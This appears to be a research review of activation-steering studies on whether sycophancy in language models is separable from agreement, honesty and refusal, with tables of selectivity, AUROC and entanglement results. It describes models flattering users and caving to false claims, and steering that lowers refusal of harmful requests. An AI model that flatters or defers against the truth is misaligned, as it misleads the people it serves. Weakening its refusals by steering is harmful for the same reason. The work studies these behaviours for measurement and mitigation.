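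The comparison of extraction methods is convincing only for traits on which each vector clearly has an effect, because two vectors can also produce similar scores when neither does much. Still, the role vectors show that quite different directions can reduce the same trait. It is safest to treat any single vector as one of several possible estimates.

### What angles can still show

The angle between two vectors shows whether they are too similar to test together. In Gemma, the role vectors for peacekeeper and pacifist had a cosine similarity of 0.85, so steering with both would be almost the same as steering with either one at twice the strength.

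Geometry can sometimes limit the size of the interference. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) derive an upper bound on how much interference between features spreads through a model, based on how much the features overlap. Their features come from a learned dictionary, a large set of directions that together reconstruct the model's activations. They train the dictionary to keep these directions nearly perpendicular. Two difference-in-means vectors have no comparable guarantee, because each may combine many such features.

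The cosine between two traits' vectors is easier to interpret alongside the cosine between two estimates of the same trait's vector. To get these estimates, the experimenter splits the examples for each trait into two halves and extracts a vector from each. If the cosine between the halves is only 0.5 for both traits, random noise also moves the cosine between the traits toward zero. Dividing the cosine between the traits by the square root of the product of the two same-trait cosines corrects for this noise. For example, a cosine of 0.3 between vectors from half the examples becomes 0.3/√(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.6. The correction does not remove flaws that both halves share, such as prompts that ask for flattery and agreement together.

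## Tests of whether sycophancy is one trait

Steering experiments give better evidence that flattery is separate from agreement than that sycophantic agreement is separate from honest agreement. Vennemeyer and colleagues argue for both separations, but they steered with only one vector at a time. They therefore tested selectivity (how much a vector changes its own trait compared with others), not whether the effects of vectors add when combined. Two studies from 2026 seem to contradict them. In one, a vector against sycophancy also reduced agreement with established facts. The other found no usable direction for giving in to a user's objections. The studies used quite different vectors, which explains much of the conflict.

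### Two kinds of agreement, and praise

In the main experiment, a user states an answer and asks the model for its own. There are four possible outcomes, depending on whether the model's answer is correct and whether it matches the user's.

| | Model's answer is correct | Model's answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the user's answer | Genuine agreement | Sycophantic agreement |
| Different from the user's answer | Correct disagreement | Incorrect disagreement |

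Praise can accompany any of the four. The questions come from simple arithmetic and eight sets of factual statements, such as which country a city is in or what a Spanish word means. The prompts introduce the user as a mathematics professor, so that calling the user brilliant for subtracting 12 from 18 is clearly excessive. The examples also include phrases that resemble praise but aren't, such as "perfectly adequate", so that the praise vector doesn't just reflect sentence structure.

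A model may repeat a false claim because it lacks the correct information. Vennemeyer and colleagues therefore kept a question only if the model could answer it correctly when asked neutrally. The correct answer had to be at least 2.7 times as likely as the next candidate, and at least 80% of 50 sampled answers had to be correct.

For each behaviour, they then calculated a difference in means on each of the nine datasets, using activations from the end of the finished answer, and extracted the main direction the nine vectors shared. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 in layers 2 to 10. The similarity fell to about 0.6 by layer 20 and 0.07 by layer 25, then partly recovered from layer 35. The praise direction's similarity to both agreement directions stayed below 0.2 in every layer.

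The vectors' ability to tell the behaviours apart changed across layers in the same way. AUROC measures this ability as the probability that a random example with the trait scores higher than a random example without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For sycophantic against genuine agreement, AUROC was 0.6 to 0.8 in layers 5 to 15 and above 0.97 in layers 20 to 30. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed a similar pattern.

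### The selectivity ratio

For each layer, Vennemeyer and colleagues divide the change in the target behaviour by the largest change in either of the other two:

selectivity = |change in target| / max(1 point, |largest cross-effect|)

The denominator is set to at least one point so that the ratio doesn't become extremely large when a cross-effect is close to zero. The next table gives the average changes over all layers, in percentage points. The last column shows the share of layers where the target changed by at least 3 points and the ratio was at least 3.

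| Model | Vector | Change in target | Largest cross-effect | Selective layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.63 | 1.02 | 54% |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.67 | 0.40 | 31% |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.34 | 0.42 | 35% |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.40 | 1.51 | 25% |
| Qwen3-4B | Genuine agreement | 4.13 | 0.24 | 17% |
| Qwen3-4B | Praise | 3.86 | 0.00 | 11% |
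| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.09 | 0.55 | 41% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Genuine agreement | 7.55 | 2.20 | 28% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.75 | 7.89 | 63% |

When the cross-effect is below one point, the ratio equals the size of the target effect. A ratio of 9 may then mean that the vector is strong rather than especially selective. The ratio can also make a large cross-effect look small. In LLaMA, the praise vector changed praise about five times as much as anything else, but its cross-effect of 7.89 points was larger than the effect of either agreement vector on its own target.

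The researchers also measured praise and agreement on different outputs. For praise, they had the model complete the words "you are" and used a classifier to label the result as negative, neutral or positive. Using separate outputs keeps the two behaviours from competing for space in one answer, but the praise test doesn't show how often the steered model would flatter a user while answering a question.

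### Double dissociation

The argument from selective steering resembles one from neuropsychology. If a brain injury destroys one ability and spares another, the spared ability may just be easier. A second patient with the opposite pattern makes that explanation unlikely, because the same ability can't be both the easier and the harder of the two. Together, the two findings are called a double dissociation. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) apply this idea to steering in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*. They call double dissociation the gold-standard evidence in cognitive science that two processes are distinct.

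A double dissociation doesn't prove that there are two independent systems, because injuries to two different parts of one interconnected system can also produce opposite patterns. Steering has a simpler problem, which is that brain injuries all lower performance, whereas the experimenters raised sycophantic agreement and lowered genuine agreement.

Half of the users' claims were true, and the knowledge filter ensured that the unsteered model answered nearly everything correctly. Genuine agreement therefore started near its maximum of 50% of all answers and had little room to rise, while sycophantic agreement started near 0% and had little room to fall. As a result, a single tendency to agree could produce the same results.

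In a hypothetical example, a model's log odds of agreeing are +4 for a true claim and −4 for a false one. One steering intervention adds 3 to both values, and another subtracts 3. The rates below are shares of all answers.

| Push along one agreement dimension | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9% | 49.1% |
| Agree more | 13.4% (+12.5) | 50.0% (+0.9) |
| Agree less | 0.05% (−0.9) | 36.6% (−12.5) |

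Each push appears to change only one behaviour, with a selectivity ratio of 12.5, even though the example model has only one dimension to change.

In the appendix, steering with coefficients half as large produces smaller changes in the same directions. A single dimension would also produce larger changes at higher strengths, so this result doesn't establish whether sycophancy is one trait.

The result for praise is less vulnerable to this problem because sycophantic agreement had plenty of room to rise. If praise and agreement shared a dimension, the praise vector should have raised agreement. In the two Qwen models, the praise vector's largest cross-effect averaged less than half a point, but in LLaMA it was 7.89 points.

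People who rate chatbots also distinguish flattery from agreement. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) reports three factors in their ratings: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. The three share an overall construct, but the scale measures how people perceive sycophancy, so the model could still have separate mechanisms for them.

### Harder questions with room to move

In a second experiment, Vennemeyer and colleagues used 2,451 prompts based on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Without steering, Qwen3-30B agreed with false claims in 49.8% of its answers and with true ones in 6.2%, so both rates could rise. They steered at layer 46 with coefficients of 32 and −32, compared with 4 in the main task.

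| Vector | Coefficient | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 49.8% | 6.2% |
| Sycophantic agreement | −32 | 45.3% | 6.0% |
| Sycophantic agreement | +32 | 52.7% | 6.3% |
| Genuine agreement | −32 | 49.6% | 5.3% |
| Genuine agreement | +32 | 50.7% | 9.1% |
| Praise | ±32 | 50.0% | 6.2% |

One dimension can't explain the two rows where an agreement vector has a positive coefficient. The sycophantic vector produced more agreement with false claims than the genuine vector did (52.7% against 50.7%), so it would have to push further along the dimension. But the genuine vector produced more agreement with true claims (9.1% against 6.3%), so it would have to push further than the sycophantic vector. This argument holds on any scale, as long as a stronger tendency to agree never lowers either rate.

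This is better evidence than the main task provides, but the differences are only about 50 and 70 answers out of 2,451. The researchers also didn't apply the knowledge filter here, so the model may have agreed with some false claims because it didn't know they were false. The selectivity ratios they report for the two agreement vectors, 4.5 and 2.9, are just the largest changes in points, because the cross-effects were all below the floor.

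SYCON-Bench tests longer conversations, in which a user presses a false assumption over several turns. Steering towards sycophantic agreement made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier on average, compared with 0.02 turns for steering towards genuine agreement. The number of times the model reversed its position rose by similar amounts, 0.14 and 0.10 respectively. Neither vector changed praise. However, both benchmarks mainly test agreement, and Vennemeyer and colleagues acknowledge that they lack a realistic benchmark for praise.

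### Agreement and truth as the two dimensions

The AUROC results don't depend on how often the steered model agrees, so floors and ceilings in those rates can't explain them. They show that the model's activations differ between the two kinds of agreement, but by definition these also differ in whether the answer is true. A model with one direction for agreement and another for truth would separate them too, even without a direction specific to sycophancy.

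Let **A** be a direction for agreeing and **T** a perpendicular direction for giving a true answer. The average activations for the four outcomes, measured from their common centre, are then

genuine agreement = **A** + **T**

sycophantic agreement = **A** − **T**

correct disagreement = −**A** + **T**

incorrect disagreement = −**A** − **T**

If the four outcomes are equally common, subtracting the average of the other three from any one of them gives a vector in that outcome's own direction. The cosine between the vectors for the two kinds of agreement is therefore

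(|**A**|² − |**T**|²) / (|**A**|² + |**T**|²)

This cosine is close to 1 when **T** is very short, 0.6 when **T** is half as long as **A**, and 0.07 when **T** is 93% as long. The cosines in Qwen3-30B are consistent with the model representing agreement from the start and adding information about truth in the middle layers.

Two general tendencies, agreeableness (**A**) and truthfulness (**T**), could also explain the steering results. Adding **A** − **T** makes the model more agreeable and less truthful. Both changes favour agreement when the user's claim is false, but they work against each other when it is true. Adding **A** + **T** makes the model more agreeable and more truthful, so both changes favour agreement only when the claim is true. Each vector could therefore mainly affect agreement with one kind of claim, even though both combine the same two tendencies.

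Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty. One test would be to apply the sycophantic vector when the user has expressed no opinion. If the vector contains −**T**, the model should make more mistakes there too. Some evidence suggests that it doesn't contain −**T**. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) found limited overlap between their directions for giving in to a user and earlier directions for truthfulness. They studied attention heads, in a task where users object to a correct answer.

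### Removing the other behaviours

Vennemeyer and colleagues also tested whether each behaviour survives the removal of the others. For each behaviour, they combined the vectors from all datasets into a subspace, a set of perpendicular directions that form the columns of a matrix U. They then removed everything in the activations that lay along those directions:

h̃ = (I − UUᵀ)h

Removing a behaviour's own subspace reduced its AUROC to roughly chance, between about 0.44 and 0.55 for sycophantic agreement. In the later layers, removing another behaviour's subspace made little difference.

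Detection of the removed behaviour falls to chance almost automatically. The vector that detects a behaviour lies in that behaviour's own subspace, so once the subspace is removed, every example scores zero apart from rounding. It is more informative that the other behaviours remain detectable, but this mostly follows from the angles between the vectors, since removing a direction perpendicular to a vector doesn't affect scores along it. In early layers, where the two agreement vectors nearly coincide, removing genuine agreement did make sycophantic agreement harder to detect.

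The steering version comes closest to a combined design. Before steering one behaviour in Qwen3-30B, the researchers removed the subspaces of the other two, and the vector still mainly changed its target behaviour. They describe what remains as the component of a behaviour that the others don't explain. If they removed the subspaces only from the steering vector, this is a test of a single orthogonalised vector. If they also removed them from the residual stream, the experiment resembles the half of a factorial design in which the other behaviours are suppressed. Calculating an interaction would then require the scores with the subspaces removed and no steering.

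Removing a subspace doesn't necessarily remove the trait, because directions nearly perpendicular to a sycophancy vector, such as the role vectors for skeptic and judge, can also change sycophancy.

### A vector that also reduced agreement with facts

Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on both sides of 25 topics. For example, the user says in one conversation that cats are better pets than dogs, and in another that dogs are better. A model that agrees both times is probably deferring to the user. Testing only one side can be misleading. The model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies but only 16% of the time with the opposite claim, which looks more like a stable preference than sycophancy.

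The steering vector was the average activation before the model disagreed minus the average before it agreed. Activations were taken at layer 8 from the last token of the prompt. On the seven topics where the model tended to agree with both sides, agreement started at 93.2% and fell by 88.9% under steering. Agreement with six well-established facts, such as that the Earth is round, fell by 20%. Testing only false versions of these facts would not have revealed this problem, because the model almost never agreed with them before steering.

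To compare the two groups from similar starting points, Buchan also reports a 14.3% fall for facts with an average baseline of 95.7%. That figure matches the average for five of the six facts. The sixth, that humans and dinosaurs did not live at the same time, started at 55%.

Buchan calls the vector non-specific, but it reduced sycophantic agreement about six times as much as it reduced agreement with those facts. That ratio counts as selective under Vennemeyer and colleagues' criteria. The two studies disagree partly about how large a cross-effect must be to matter. In log odds, the effect on facts was about a third of the effect on sycophantic agreement, which is harder to dismiss.

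This experiment avoids the main task's problem with opposite pushes, since both kinds of agreement started high and could fall. But a ceiling may still hide a difference between them. The model agreed with several facts in all 20 attempts, which could mean log odds of 4 or of 12. If its log odds of agreeing were much higher for the facts than for the opinions about pets, an equal push would lower its rate of agreement with the opinions far more. Buchan therefore hasn't quite ruled out a uniform push towards disagreement, and notes that agreement with both sides of a topic may measure how shallow the agreement is.

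The side effect also depended on the prompt. The prompt in the main experiment asked the model to talk like a friend in a casual conversation. At half the steering strength, agreement with three of the facts fell from 100% to 97% under that prompt and from 100% to 70% under a neutral one, a drop of about nine answers out of 30. Buchan suggests that the vector might overlap with refusal.

These findings are largely compatible with the earlier ones. Buchan's vector contrasts all agreement with all disagreement, so it should affect both kinds of agreement. It also comes from an early layer, and Vennemeyer and colleagues found only a general agreement signal in early layers.

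### Agreement that changes the model's mind

Because of the knowledge filter, the model in the study by Vennemeyer and colleagues would have given the same correct answer without the user's claim, so its genuine agreement involves no deference. Genuine and sycophantic agreement are harder to separate when a model should change its answer because of what the user says.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compares how often models sycophantically adopt users' claims with how often they take up useful new information. The two rates correlated at 0.90 across open-weight models and several treatments for sycophancy, including steering. This correlation could arise because some models are generally less likely to change their answers than others, so it is only indirect evidence of a shared mechanism.

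*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) found that yielding to unsupported pressure and revising an answer in response to real evidence relied on overlapping neurons and attention heads, and that their steering vectors pointed in similar directions. Orthogonalised steering improved selectivity modestly, by an amount that varied between models. A vector that reduces sycophancy without affecting a model's agreement with what it already knows may therefore still make the model worse at learning from a user's correction.

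### The search for a capitulation direction

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, studied what happens when a user challenges a model's correct answer. Qwen2.5-1.5B switched to a wrong answer 41.8% of the time and Llama-3.2-1B 43.1%. The researchers looked for a direction that predicts the switch before the model starts its second answer. They compared cases where the model switched with cases where it kept its answer to the same question, so that the topic could not create a false signal.

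An early test on 52 conversations gave an AUROC of 0.81, but it scored the same examples that had produced the vector. When the researchers left out each question in turn and scored it with a vector built from the others, the AUROC fell to 0.53. With the full data, the best results were 0.582 for Qwen and 0.548 for Llama, well below the 0.70 they had set in advance as the minimum for a usable direction. The same procedure reached an AUROC of 1 when detecting whether the prompt contained a challenge, so it could find a direction when there was one.

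They had planned to test the direction causally only if it passed, and it didn't, so they ran no steering experiments. Their result shows how easily a small sample can produce an apparent direction in a space with more than a thousand dimensions, but it doesn't show that steering would fail.

The main differences between this study and the others are in the next table, which includes the experiment by Baez and colleagues.

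| Study | Contrast behind the vector | Where the activations come from | Model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vennemeyer and colleagues | Each behaviour present or absent | End of the answer | 4 to 70 billion |
| Buchan | Disagreeing or agreeing, on mixed topics | Before the answer | 8 billion |
| Aamir and Bin Adil | Giving in or holding firm, on the same question | Before the second answer | 1 to 1.5 billion |
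| Baez and colleagues | Giving in or holding firm, for facts and opinions separately | End of the second answer | 8 and 12 billion |

The position of the activations probably matters most. Activations from before the answer can only reflect a tendency to agree or disagree, while those from the end can record what the model did. Baez and colleagues trained a classifier on the text of the answers alone, and its AUROC was within 0.03 of the activation-based classifier's in Gemma-3-12B and within 0.08 in Llama-3.1-8B. Much of what the activation-based classifier detects may therefore be a record of the behaviour and not its cause. Model size could also matter, but the studies differ in too many other ways to isolate its effect.

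A direction that detects sycophancy almost perfectly may still be poor for steering. Genadi and colleagues could identify sycophantic replies from the residual stream of Gemma-3-4B with 99.6% accuracy. Steering there raised the model's accuracy after a user's challenge only from 42.6% to 46.9%, while random vectors added to the MLP outputs gave 45.1%. Steering a small set of attention heads raised it to 53.6%. In Llama-3.2-3B, steering the residual stream raised accuracy from 37.2% to 39.0%, while steering attention heads raised it to 49.3%. A failure to separate two traits in the residual stream may therefore be due more to where the experimenter steers than to the traits.

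### Facts and opinions in two models

Baez and colleagues found that whether sycophancy is one trait can also depend on the model, even with the same method. They compared giving in on facts with giving in on opinions. Their test sets contained equal numbers of sycophantic and non-sycophantic examples, so the rates could rise or fall.

| | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between the two vectors | 0.84 | −0.11 |
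| Largest change with the matching vector, facts | 68 points | 22 points |
| Largest change with the matching vector, opinions | 80 points | 59 points |
| Largest changes with the vectors swapped | 64 and 82 points | 11 and 19 points |

In Gemma, either vector works about equally well on both types, as we would expect if they were one trait. In Llama, each vector is much weaker on the other type but still has some effect, so the two types are only partly separate. Whether sycophantic agreement is one trait or two may therefore depend on the model.

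Baez and colleagues then applied both vectors to Llama at once, with a separate coefficient for each. The lowest sycophancy rates they reached without damaging the answers were 9% for facts and 7% for opinions. With one vector made from both types of example, the lowest rates were 11% and 14%. Two coefficients allow more settings than one, so a lower minimum is likely even if the two types of sycophancy are not separate. The researchers compared only these minimums and did not calculate an interaction, although a grid of two coefficients includes the conditions needed to calculate one.

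## Refusal and honesty measured beside sycophancy

Steering a model to refuse less often also tends to make it more sycophantic. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) found this by steering one behaviour at a time and measuring many others. Its results therefore show how steering one behaviour affects others, but not whether those effects change when several behaviours are steered at once. As of October 2026, no published study appears to have steered sycophancy, honesty and refusal in all eight combinations.

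### What SteeringSafety steers and measures

The benchmark sorts 18 datasets under seven headings: refusal, bias, hallucination, social behaviours, reasoning, epistemic integrity and normative judgement. Bias and hallucination each count as two perspectives, making nine perspectives in total. The four social behaviours are sycophancy, favouring the developer's own products, posing as human and trying to keep the user chatting. Epistemic integrity combines TruthfulQA with a test of "sneaking", in which the model changes the meaning of a statement the user asked it to rephrase.

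Siu and colleagues compared five methods of steering three open models (Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B) to refuse less, hallucinate less and show less bias. They never steered sycophancy, so the benchmark shows how steering refusal affects sycophancy but not the reverse.

| Method | How it finds the direction | What it does to the activations |
|---|---|---|
| DIM | Difference in means | Removes the part along the direction |
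| ACE | Difference in means | Sets that part to its average in examples without the trait |
| CAA | Difference in means on two-option questions | Adds the vector after the user's prompt |
| PCA | Direction in which the examples vary most | Adds the vector at one layer |
| LAT | Direction in which differences between random pairs of examples vary most | Adds vectors at several layers |

The effectiveness score is the share of the possible improvement that steering achieves. If y is the unsteered score on a scale from 0 to 1 and y′ the steered score, effectiveness is (y′ − y)/(1 − y), averaged over the target's datasets. Entanglement measures the side effects:

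entanglement = √(average of (y′ − y)² over all datasets outside the target)

Squaring gives large changes more weight. If four other scores change by 0, 0, 0 and 20 points, the entanglement is 10, although the average change is 5. Squaring also removes the sign, so an improvement counts as much as a decline.

### Less refusal, more sycophancy

The table gives entanglement in percentage points, averaged over the three models and all five methods. It leaves out political views, for which neither direction counts as better.

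| Steered towards | Refusal | Hallucination | Social behaviours | Epistemic integrity | Normative judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less refusal | | 3.2 | 12.9 | 6.6 | 9.7 |
| Less hallucination | 0.8 | | 4.2 | 3.1 | 6.9 |
| Less bias | 0.7 | 2.2 | 3.7 | 3.1 | 3.4 |

Siu and colleagues also split each squared value into a harmful and a beneficial part. When they reduced refusal, 99% of the squared change in social behaviours was harmful, and sycophancy and user retention both became significantly worse. The largest fall in any social behaviour was 76%. For epistemic integrity, only 30% of the squared change was harmful, the lowest share of the 18 combinations they report, and scores for truthfulness and faithful rephrasing mostly improved. This contrast with sycophancy is some evidence against a single dimension running from honesty to sycophancy. However, each figure averages over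 several datasets whose scores may have changed differently.

The link between refusal and sycophancy may simply reflect how sycophancy was judged, rather than a shared trait. The judge looked for "even slight dishonesty in order to reinforce the user's echo chambers", and a model that declines to answer does not do that. Fewer refusals would therefore mean more sycophantic answers even if nothing else changed. Refusal rates on the sycophancy prompts would show how much of the effect arises this way.

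The table also exaggerates how much more closely refusal is connected to other behaviours than hallucination and bias are. Two methods closed more than half of the gap for refusal in Llama and Qwen, whereas bias steering always closed less than 20% and hallucination steering had modest, inconsistent effects. Stronger steering can cause more side effects. But the other three methods barely changed refusal and still count in its averages, so 12.9 points probably understates the side effects of the two that worked.

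A floor effect may hide the effect of hallucination steering on refusal, because the models complied with fewer than 5% of harmful requests before steering. At rates this low, a rise from 1% to 2% is only one percentage point but 0.7 in log odds, so an entanglement of 0.8 points does not show that hallucination steering has no effect on refusal.

The sycophancy measurements are rough, based on 110 prompts with answers cut off after 64 tokens. In earlier tests, the judge's agreement with people averaged 0.71 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Siu and colleagues treat results on these social behaviours as indicative trends.

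### Where the pattern changes

Refusal steering affected social behaviours the most in all three sizes of Qwen tested, from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Other side effects depended on the model. Reducing refusal made Llama much worse on explicit bias and commonsense morality but hardly affected Qwen on either. Hallucination steering moved Gemma's political answers to the left by up to 28% and Llama's to the right by up to 25%.

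Side effects also depend on the steering method. When Siu and colleagues steered Llama away from unsupported factual claims, PCA also reduced contradictions of a supplied text, while CAA increased them. When they steered Llama towards better moral judgements with CAA and ACE, it contradicted supplied texts less often but became more biased and made more unsupported claims.

The choice of settings limits how much entanglement the main results can show. Siu and colleagues discarded any setting that noticeably changed the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions. Without this filter, entanglement often more than doubled. They also tried conditional steering, which intervenes only when the prompt's activations resemble those of the target task. For refusal, this reduced entanglement while remaining about as effective. That is useful in practice, but it is little evidence of whether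 traits are separate, because a vector switched off for sycophancy prompts can't affect sycophancy.

Siu and colleagues suggest that superposition may cause entanglement. In superposition, a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts' directions overlap. They present this as a hypothesis and don't test it in their experiments.

### Judging a request harmful and refusing it

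Researchers often derive refusal vectors by comparing a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu, for example, subtract the average activations for harmless prompts from those for harmful ones. The two sets differ in at least two ways, because the model may represent the harmful prompts as harmful and is also about to refuse them, so the resulting vector combines both differences.

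Jiachen Zhao and colleagues reported in 2025 that models represent harmfulness and refusal as separate directions. Steering along the harmfulness direction could make a model treat a harmless request as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tended to make it refuse without changing its judgement of the request. These are cross-effects again, but they show that "refusal" can refer to either of two vectors with different effects.

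The distinction between judging a request harmful and declining it matters for sycophancy. If a user insists that a doubtful request is harmless, a sycophantic model may believe them and refuse less. A vector that changes how harmful the request seems could therefore interact with a sycophancy vector, while one that affects only the decision to decline might not. SteeringSafety contains both kinds. Its CAA refusal vector targets the judgement, because it comes from the question "Is the following instruction harmful?" This vector hardly changed refusal, as expected if judgement and refusal are separate, but neither did the PCA version, which used the requests themselves. Comparing requests that people rate as equally harmful, some of which the model refuses and some of which it answers, would give a cleaner refusal vector.

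*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* offers a stricter test than the angle between two such vectors. It calls directions a and b representationally independent if removing b from the activations leaves their alignment with a unchanged, and the reverse also holds:

cos(h, a) = cos(h without b, a)

cos(h, b) = cos(h without a, b)

Both conditions must hold at every layer considered. Perpendicular directions can fail the test because later layers may calculate the part along a from the part along b.

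Representational independence concerns activations, so it doesn't guarantee that two vectors' effects on behaviour will add. Steering along a refusal direction could leave the sycophancy direction unchanged in every layer and still prevent a sycophantic answer by ending the conversation. The test does help locate an interaction, because if two directions pass it but their vectors interact in the scores, competition for the answer or the scale of the scores becomes a more likely cause.

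Refusal and sycophancy vectors also differ in how closely they match what the model does unsteered. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu disabled connections in Qwen2.5-7B that normally produce the refusal signal, then restored only the component of the activations along the refusal direction. This recovered 94% of the lost signal. For sycophancy, they gave the model a sycophantic instruction but replaced the activations' component along the sycophancy direction with its value under the opposite instruction. This replacement accounted for less than a third of the behavioural difference between the two instructions. An interaction between these two vectors would therefore be better evidence about the model's ordinary refusals than about its ordinary sycophancy.

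### Disagreement as a possible form of refusal

The refusal direction may also affect experiments that aren't meant to steer refusal. Buchan's vector against sycophancy also reduced agreement with established facts. Buchan suggests that the vector overlaps with refusal, which is plausible because both behaviours involve withholding what the user asked for, but this is untested. Buchan also cites Li et al. (2026), who found that vectors for apparently unrelated behaviours changed how easily people could get a model to comply with harmful requests. The cosine between each vector and the refusal direction predicted the size of the change.

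To test the conjecture, one could measure the cosine between the disagreement vector and a refusal vector from the same layer, and the refusal rate on harmless questions when the model is steered with the disagreement vector. Up to 12% of the answers in Buchan's main range of steering strengths were invalid, and some of those may have been refusals.

Even if an overlap were confirmed, it would be a property of the vector, and the traits might still be separate. Buchan compared the main directions of variation in the activations for sycophantic and factual agreement. On a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular, their similarity was 0.15, compared with 0.32 for random splits of the same activations. The steering vector overlapped equally with both sets of directions. The two kinds of agreement were therefore distinct in the activations, but this vector could not target them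 separately.

### Three meanings of honesty

Researchers may design an honesty vector to make a model give true answers, state what it believes, or admit uncertainty. These goals lead to the same answer when the model knows the truth and is sure of it, but can lead to different answers otherwise. In the following cases, a user makes a false claim and asks whether the model agrees.

| The model's belief | True answer | Answer stating its belief | Answer admitting uncertainty |
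|---|---|---|---|
| The claim is certainly false | Disagree | Disagree | Disagree |
| The claim is probably false | Disagree | Disagree | "Probably not, but I'm unsure" |
| The claim is certainly true | Disagree | Agree | Agree |

In the first row, every kind of honesty opposes sycophantic agreement. Vennemeyer and colleagues kept only questions of this type in their main experiment, so agreeing with a false claim always meant saying something the model didn't believe. If an honesty vector reduced sycophancy on these questions, the result would follow from the definitions of the two traits and wouldn't be evidence that they share a mechanism. In the last row, a vector for stating beliefs could increase agreement with false claims, and a researcher who scores answers against the truth might record that as sycophancy.

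A vector trained only on questions the model can answer correctly can't separate what is true from what the model believes, since the two change together in every example. Separating them requires training questions that the model reliably gets wrong.

A model that admits uncertainty more often may seem less sycophantic even if it remains just as deferential. Suppose a model agrees with 60% of false claims and 90% of true ones, and a vector makes it answer "I'm not sure" 40% of the time in both cases. Agreement falls to 36% for false claims and 54% for true ones. A test with only false claims would show a large improvement. A judge that counts "I'm not sure" as declining to answer would also find a link with refusal.

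The hallucination vectors in SteeringSafety combine several of these aims. The training set for contradictions of a supplied text has 377 examples of three kinds.

| What the text contains | Correct response | Share of examples |
|---|---|---|
| A claim that conflicts with the model's knowledge | Answer from the text | 21% |
| Two claims that contradict each other | Point out the conflict | 30% |
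| No answer to the question | Decline to guess | 49% |

The first kind of example rewards the model for repeating a claim it has reason to think false, which is closer to sycophantic agreement than to honesty. The third rewards it for admitting ignorance. A vector averaged over all three kinds could increase or decrease sycophancy, depending on which kind dominates. In SteeringSafety's results for both kinds of hallucination, 62% of the squared change in social behaviours was harmful and 38% was beneficial.

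The other hallucination dataset contrasts correct answers to factual questions with plausible wrong ones, so it targets truth. But even with the best settings for each method, the three main models scored only about 9–15% on the validation questions. They evidently lacked most of the facts, and steering can't supply a fact that a model never learned. Weak steering effects on this dataset are therefore little evidence about whether the models have a direction for answering in line with what they have learned.

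### An experiment with eight conditions

Crossing the three vectors requires eight conditions: no vector, each vector alone, each pair, and all three together. The MAT-Steer method, covered in a later section, also steers several attributes at once, but it is designed to improve them together, which doesn't require all eight conditions.

The prompts must allow for refusal, sycophancy and dishonesty, and honesty needs its own question. If a prompt only asks whether the model agrees with a claim it knows to be false, agreeing is itself dishonest, so sycophancy and honesty can't be scored independently. One solution is to ask two questions in the same prompt. For example, the model plays an assistant for a supplement company. Its instructions say that the product interacts with blood thinners and ask it to promote the product. A user who claims to be a pharmacist says that antibiotics cure flu,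 asks whether the assistant agrees, and then asks whether the product is safe with blood thinners. The model can decline to give medical advice, accept the false claim or conceal the interaction.

In a second version, the user would correctly say that antibiotics don't cure flu. If a vector changes agreement equally in both versions, it affects agreement in general. The experimenter should first ask the same questions without stating an opinion, to check how the model answers them, and keep prompts that produce each of the three behaviours sometimes but not always.

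Separate judges would then score each response for refusal, agreement with the claim and disclosure of the interaction. The experimenter should report agreement and disclosure both for all prompts and for only the questions that the model answers in all eight conditions.

The refusal vector has to be fairly weak. Siu and colleagues did not steer towards refusal because earlier studies had found that doing so makes models refuse everything. If the vector had that effect here, the four of the eight conditions that use it would contain no answers to score.

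In the illustration below, the refusal vector makes the model decline half of all questions, and the sycophancy vector raises agreement with false claims from 20% to 60% of answered questions. The figures below are rates of agreement over all prompts.

| Vectors applied | Three separate traits | Honesty is the opposite of sycophancy | Refusal vector includes disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% | 20% |
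| Sycophancy | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Honesty | 20% | 4% | 20% |
| Refusal | 10% | 10% | 4% |
| Sycophancy and honesty | 60% | 20% | 60% |
| Sycophancy and refusal | 30% | 30% | 18% |
| Honesty and refusal | 10% | 2% | 4% |
| All three | 30% | 10% | 18% |

Even when the three traits are separate, sycophancy and refusal show an interaction of −20 points, solely because a model that refuses a question can't also give a sycophantic answer to it. The interaction is zero when only answered questions are counted.

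In the second column, the honesty vector lowers the log odds of agreement by as much as the sycophancy vector raises them, so the two cancel when applied together. Their interaction is zero in log odds but −24 points in rates, because a rate cannot fall below zero. Refusal is a separate trait here too, but it halves every rate, which shrinks the −24 to −12 and produces a three-way interaction of +12 points. A three-way interaction in overall rates is therefore poor evidence that three traits share a mechanism. The best evidence that sycophancy and honesty are a single dimension would be that the sycophancy vector also reduces disclosure by a corresponding amount on a question where the user has expressed no opinion.

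The third column represents Buchan's conjecture, with a refusal vector that also lowers the log odds of agreement by 1. The interaction between sycophancy and refusal is about −26 points, which would be hard to distinguish from −20. The cross-effect is much clearer, because agreement among answered questions falls to 8% under the refusal vector alone, whereas it would stay at 20% if the traits were separate.

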